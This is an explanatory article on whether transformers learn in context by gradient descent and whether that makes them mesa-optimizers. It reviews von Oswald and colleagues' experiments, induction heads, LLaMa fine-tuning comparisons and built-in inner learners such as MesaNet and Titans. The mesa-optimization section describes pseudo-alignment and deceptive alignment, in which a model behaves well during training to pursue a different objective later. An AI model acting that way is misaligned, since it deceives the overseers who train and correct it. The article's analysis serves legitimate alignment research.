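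These results are partly due to the architecture. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that every layer of a linear transformer maintains a linear model of the examples, whatever the transformer's weights, so we should expect to find one in a trained transformer. Training determines only how that linear model changes from layer to layer, and it does not always produce GD++. When the amount of noise in the data varied from task to task, trained linear transformers outperformed GD++ by adjusting to the noise and adding something like momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

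### Softmax and nonlinear tasks

Language models use softmax attention, which matches GD less closely than attention without softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues could not tune a single softmax head to reach the loss of one GD step. Softmax raises e to the power of each score s, which is roughly 1 + s when s is small. GD needs only the s term, but the 1 adds every example's value to the output, regardless of how closely its input resembles the query.

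A second head can remove most of this error. If its scores have the opposite sign and the layer subtracts its output, the result is (1 + s) − (1 − s) = 2s. The trained two-headed layer learned much the same solution, with unwanted entries in one head's matrices almost exactly canceling those in the other's. It came much closer to GD than the single head but did not match it. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the numbers in each token, also reduced performance.

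*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the cancellation. It found that softmax heads reliably separate into a positive and a negative group during training. Together the groups approximate one step of "debiased" gradient descent, and they predict better than a single head can. Softmax attention also adapted to inputs longer than those in training, an advantage over linear attention, which needs a scaling factor that depends on the input length.

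Linear models are also too simple for most tasks, so Proposition 2 adds a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small network that processes each token separately in a standard transformer. The MLP turns x into a list of features m(x), and the attention layer then takes a GD step on the model Wm(x). In effect, this trains the last layer of a deeper network, as in the derivation for HyperTransformer.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of random height and phase, with 10 points from each. They compared a fully trained transformer with a control whose attention weights they fixed to the construction, so that only the earlier parts could train. The two models' predicted curves were almost the same both before and after the attention step.

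### Separate tokens and induction heads

So far, each token has held both an input x and its target y. Text does not come in such pairs, and most studies of in-context learning put x and y in separate tokens. Proposition 3 states that one attention layer can merge them. If every token also includes a code for its position, the query of an x token can match the position of the next token, and the layer then copies y from that token.

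To see whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained a two-layer model on alternating x and y tokens. Its loss eventually fell to that of one GD step, not two, but this took about ten times as much training as with merged tokens. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output for each token became sensitive only to the token right after it. This is consistent with the first layer copying tokens and the second taking the GD step. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they could not get the model to train without softmax in the first layer. Softmax interferes with the gradient step but seems to make copying easy to learn.

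The same division of labor appears in induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents as a major source of in-context learning in language models. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the word that followed it more likely to come next. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the head makes "sat" more likely. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied how these heads form in a simplified two-layer transformer and found that the training time they need grows with the square of the input's length.

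Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that an induction head could be a special case of in-context gradient descent. Suppose a first layer has paired each word with its successor, as in (cat, sat) and (sat, on), and that the vectors for any two different words have a dot product of zero. After one gradient descent step from W = 0, the prediction is the sum of all the successors, each multiplied by the dot product of its word with the current one. If the current word is "cat", only the earlier "cat" has a nonzero dot product with it, so the prediction is a multiple of "sat". But a head that only looks up the matching word would produce the same output, so finding induction heads in a language model is not by itself evidence that the model learns by gradient descent.

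## Is in-context gradient descent mesa-optimization?

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote in an early version of the 2023 paper's abstract that trained transformers "implement gradient descent in their forward pass". In the version published at the ICML conference, they wrote that transformers "become mesa-optimizers", meaning that the networks use gradient descent to learn a model while processing their input. The experiments with single linear layers support the earlier wording well, but the later wording is a stronger claim because a mesa-optimizer must meet further conditions.

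### The definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The options can be plans, outputs or, in the case of gradient descent, weights. The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not the results it produces. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did all the searching. The training process that sets a network's weights is the base optimizer, and if the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

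Training selects a network that does well on the base objective, which is whatever the training loss measures. A mesa-optimizer's own objective, the mesa-objective, has to agree with the base objective only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and no one can tell which from its behavior until it enters a maze with blue doors and red objects. They call this kind of mismatch pseudo-alignment. It is more worrying than an ordinary error because the agent would still navigate skillfully, but toward the wrong thing.

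The claim that language models are mesa-optimizers because they learn in context by gradient descent depends on four premises: training produced the algorithm, the algorithm is a form of optimization, it has an objective of its own, and language models run it too.

### Did training produce the algorithm?

The trained layers came to match the weight construction without anyone setting their weights by hand. By contrast, the designers of Universal Planning Networks, an example in the 2019 paper, built gradient descent into the system.

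But von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks specifically to solve regression problems from examples, so in-context learning was the likely result. Blaine, who works at the AI company Noeon Research and runs the group AI Safety Tokyo, made this objection in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the Alignment Forum. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT to predict the next word, and it became a few-shot learner as well. The networks trained on regression could still be mesa-optimizers under the 2019 definition. Hubinger and colleagues discuss earlier systems that researchers had deliberately trained to learn new tasks, and judge that work on those systems came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. Still, the worry in alignment is mainly about optimization that appears without anyone training for it.

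A follow-up paper used a less directed kind of training. Four of the seven original authors worked on it, though not Zhmoginov. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, concede that in-context learning in the earlier set-up was "no longer an emergent phenomenon, but is 'forced' by the training regime". This time they trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do, although the items were lists of numbers instead of words. In the simplest case each item followed from the last by the rule

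sₜ₊₁ = Wsₜ + noise

with a new random matrix W for every sequence. In two dimensions, W might move a point 30 degrees around a circle at every step in one sequence and 50 degrees in another. Memorizing any one W is useless, so the network has to work it out from the sequence so far.

The first layer learned to copy each item into the token that follows it, which the researchers call token binding. They checked this with linear probes, simple models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal values. After training, a probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Token binding turns the sequence into a set of worked examples, with each item as an input and the next item as its target.

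To study the next stage separately, the researchers gave a single linear layer tokens that were already bound. It learned, almost exactly, to take one gradient descent step on

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

where Φ is an estimate of W and the sum covers the items so far. Networks with six linear layers were harder to explain. Their weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head with almost no loss, but the researchers could not match this compressed algorithm exactly to their theory. They relied on probes instead, which found that the next item became easier to decode at each successive layer, as it should if every layer improves the estimate. This is weaker evidence than matching weights, because a probe can detect information that the network does not use.

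The results for ordinary transformers, with softmax and the other standard parts, were better than one might have expected from the 2023 paper. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell in almost the same way as the error of a hand-built algorithm run for seven steps. This algorithm first transforms the inputs so that a single step of gradient descent comes close to the least-squares answer. When the items were long lists of numbers, the researchers could replace any one softmax layer after the first with a linear one and the error rose only slightly. So training can produce this kind of learning without any instruction to learn from examples, at least on artificial sequences that suit least squares.

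### Is the algorithm optimization?

Gradient descent is one of the 2019 paper's examples of an optimizer, since it searches possible weights for ones with low loss. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes the commenter davidad, who took the 2023 results as "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

The same summary quotes an objection from another commenter, nostalgebraist, who argues that any program "optimizes" some function, because one can always choose a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does. For nostalgebraist, the word therefore means little unless the program could adapt to a different objective. The attention layer in the weight construction can't adapt in this way. It computes the errors Wx − y, which gradient descent on the squared error requires. Gradient descent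 on the absolute error would need only the sign of each error, and no input can make the layer switch to it. In nostalgebraist's terms, the transformer implements "gradient descent on squared error" as one fixed operation, rather than having a general method of gradient descent that it applies to squared error.

This is a fair description of the layer, but the 2019 definition doesn't require an interchangeable objective, so a chess program that can only play to win is still an optimizer. The claim also isn't empty, as it would be for a bottle cap, because von Oswald and colleagues compared the network's weights as well as its predictions.

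It is less clear that a single step amounts to a search. As in the induction-head example, one step from W = 0 only adds up the known answers, weighted by similarity. A statistician could describe this as a crude form of averaging without mentioning gradient descent. The layer evaluates one candidate for W, the starting one, and updates it by a fixed formula. Blaine says a gradient step on a linear model is so simple that one would almost expect a linear attention layer to be able to express it, but gives von Oswald and colleagues a lot of credit for showing that training finds this solution.

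The description fits better when layers are stacked. In the earlier worked example, three layers moved the prediction from 0 to 5.25, against a true answer of 6. This is repeated improvement toward a goal, even though the number of layers fixes the number of steps and the network cannot take more if the error is still too large. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a forum post, argues that gradient descent should rarely discover optimization algorithms that loop. The post's author at first thought the 2023 paper had refuted this claim, but decided on reflection that finding an odd variant of gradient descent in simplified one-layer transformers did not refute it.

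It is also less clear which algorithm the deeper networks use. Blaine suspected that GD++ fitted so well because it gave the researchers extra settings to adjust after plain gradient descent had failed to match. The follow-up paper partly answers this, because the researchers tuned their hand-built algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the transformer, and the two still agreed. Blaine also wondered why GD++ appears in deeper models but not in single layers. GD++ transforms the inputs for the next layer to use, so a single-layer network gains nothing from it.

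### Does it have an objective of its own?

The base optimizer adjusts the transformer's weights to reduce its prediction error across all the training sequences, while the inner algorithm adjusts an implicit model to reduce the squared error on the examples in a single input. In the follow-up paper, von Oswald and colleagues call the inner objective a mesa-objective. Reducing the inner error normally helps reduce the base optimizer's error too, because a model that fits the earlier items tends to predict the next one.

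One of their experiments shows that the two can differ. The researchers took transformers trained on the number sequences and gave them ordinary regression problems, written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks had never trained on such problems, but their error fell as the examples accumulated. However, they did worse than they could have, and their error rose briefly over the first few examples. This happened because token binding joins every pair of neighbors, so the network learns from the correct pair (x₁, y₁) but also from the meaningless pair (y₁, x₂). With n examples there are n − 1 meaningless pairs. Ordinary least squares showed the same early rise when given the same overlapping pairs. Training one extra token to place between the examples improved the results considerably.

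This resembles pseudo-alignment in that, on unfamiliar data, the network competently fits a set of pairs that is no longer the right one. But it is also a learned behavior that fails to transfer, which can be described without attributing goals to the network.

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter accepted that the networks might be optimizers but argued that most of the worry concerns consequentialist ones, which choose outputs by their effects on the real world, since most functions are safe to optimize. Another replied that the 2019 definition doesn't require consequentialism and that the paper had used the word consistently with it. Both seem right. A network that fits a line to ten points can satisfy the definition without posing the danger that made the definition useful. The most serious case that Hubinger and colleagues describe is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer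 behaves well during training so that it can pursue another objective later. Such a system would need to model the training process and expect the threat of modification to end. The regression networks do neither, and their inner model starts afresh with every input.

Later writing on alignment has not always distinguished learned learning algorithms from divergent goals. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, presents mesa-optimization as a structural problem in which models develop objectives that diverge from their training, and cites work on in-context learning as a development of the idea. That work is evidence for learned learning algorithms but offers very little evidence for divergent goals.

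### Do language models do the same?

Blaine doubts that regression is a good stand-in for prompting GPT with examples. Suppose the prompt gives the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for the capital of Germany. The model has already learned that the answer is Berlin, but without the examples it might reasonably continue with another quiz question. The examples show that an answer should follow. In the regression experiments, the task is always to predict a function's output, and the network can get information about the particular function only from the input.

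The forum user abhayesian takes a more favorable view in *Trying to become a shoggoth whisperer*. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, 12-layer transformers learned small two-layer neural networks from examples about as accurately as 5,000 steps of ordinary gradient descent. Averaging the nearest examples could not explain this. But matching gradient descent's accuracy does not show that the transformers used gradient descent. At one step per layer, they could take only 12 steps. These transformers, too, had been trained directly on in-context learning.

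In 2023, Dai and colleagues argued that GPT language models learn in context by a hidden form of fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. They compared a model's response to examples in the prompt with the effect of one gradient descent step on the same examples. Blaine objected that they had built several of the similarities they listed into the comparison, and that the highest similarity between attention patterns was 0.687, where identical algorithms should give 1. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found a more basic problem, which was that untrained models scored at least as high on the similarity measures as trained ones. The same paper points out that in-context learning happens in a forward pass, where each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, while ordinary gradient descent also sends information back from later layers. A version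 of gradient descent that respects this limit resembled in-context learning more closely.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) ran a broader comparison on LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it between one and eight examples from tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples for 200 passes and tested them without the examples in the prompt. In some copies they changed all the weights, and in others only the value matrix of one layer, where the 2023 construction places the implicit model. They compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the predictions less than replacing the examples with fine-tuning did.

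Fine-tuning also needed far more data. These are the accuracies of the fine-tuned model, counting an answer as correct only if the right label was more probable than every other token in the vocabulary:

| Task | 8 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Fine-tuning on hundreds of examples did about as well as prompting with a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may use the examples in a prompt to recognize a task it already knows, which agrees with Blaine's account of the quiz on capitals.

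Their other arguments vary in strength. At LLaMa's size, more than 99.99% of the key and query entries in the weight construction would be zero, a far higher share than in the real matrices. This is weak evidence, because rewriting the tokens in different coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing the computation. The order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMa's predictions changed when the researchers shuffled eight examples. One possible reply is that each token in a language model can use only the tokens before it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, explains that the construction then becomes online gradient descent, which learns as the examples arrive and may never converge on the best answer. Online learning does depend on order, but Shen and colleagues also tested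 two variants that process examples in sequence, and in-context learning was still considerably more sensitive to order.

These results are strong evidence that prompting a language model is not equivalent to fine-tuning it. They are weaker evidence that the network contains no small implicit model that learns by gradient descent, since the researchers could not search every subset of the weights for one. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

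Later theory has found more general equivalences, but their generality is a drawback for this question. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a small change to the weights of the MLP after the attention layer can reproduce any effect the context has on a token in a transformer block. Suppose the attention layer outputs (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it, and the MLP first multiplies this output by a matrix W. Adding the second column of W to the first has the same effect as the context, because the new matrix maps (1, 0) to what W maps (1, 1) to. As more tokens arrive, the equivalent weight changes form a series that can be written as gradient descent.

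The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network, so it cannot show that training has produced a learning algorithm. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent, which is a mathematical version of nostalgebraist's complaint. For example, raising a weight w by 2 is one step on the loss −2w with a learning rate of 1. But Dherin and colleagues argue that the particular changes are informative because they measure what each token contributes. In experiments on learning linear functions, they found that these changes followed a similar course to real fine-tuning.

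Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts at a task along with their scores. They constructed weights with which attention imitates REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely in proportion to their reward. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several real language models, attention gave more weight to high-scoring examples, and the outputs shifted toward them. Many other mechanisms would also lead a model to copy its best attempts, so this result does not establish that the models use a gradient method.

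Some researchers now start from the premise that gradient descent and learning from a prompt differ. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes an attempt to make gradient descent on a language model behave more like learning from a prompt. The 2023 paper identified weights that make a single linear layer perform gradient descent on an inner loss, but none of these studies identifies such weights in a pretrained language model.

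### Inner learning by design

Engineers can also build an inner learner directly into a network. The follow-up paper introduced the mesa-layer, which finds the least-squares solution for everything in the context so far, with a small penalty on large weights. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the input 3, a single mesa-layer with a negligible penalty could answer 6, whereas three gradient descent layers reached 5.25. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed seven-layer transformers on the number sequences. The researchers took this as further support for their theory, but a component that solves least-squares problems exactly should do well on these tasks no matter which algorithm ordinary transformers use.

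The first mesa-layer had to process a sequence one step at a time, which made training slow. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) developed a version that can process many steps in parallel and used it to train language models with up to a billion weights. These models predicted text better than transformers of the same basic design and better than several recent recurrent networks, which compress the context into a fixed-size memory. However, the MesaNet models were worse than transformers at recalling details from the context. The new layer uses an iterative solver that can stop once its error is small enough, so the number of solver steps varies with the text. This makes it a clearer case of search than a stack of layers that each take one step.

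Titans, a Google design that can handle contexts of more than 2 million tokens, has a memory that is a small neural network whose weights change while the model reads. In *Titans + MIRAS*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) explain that the model uses the gradient of an inner loss to measure surprise. Unexpected input produces a larger gradient, which changes the memory more. Their wider framework, MIRAS, treats the inner loss as a design choice. One variant replaces squared error with a loss that is less sensitive to outliers, so that a single typo does not distort the memory.

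These systems certainly contain optimizers, but training did not discover them. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction when they call TreeQN, a game-playing agent with a built-in planner, "an optimizer by design". The designers of a mesa-layer or of Titans choose the inner loss and can inspect it, which removes much of the uncertainty about what the system is optimizing. However, ordinary training still determines the keys and values, and therefore which associations the inner learner forms.

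Built-in learners may also run for much longer than a single prompt. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention*, argue that an agent that learns from a lifetime of context on fixed hardware will need attention of this kind, because the memory of softmax attention grows with every token. They consider current versions inadequate because the memories hold too little or take too much compute to update.
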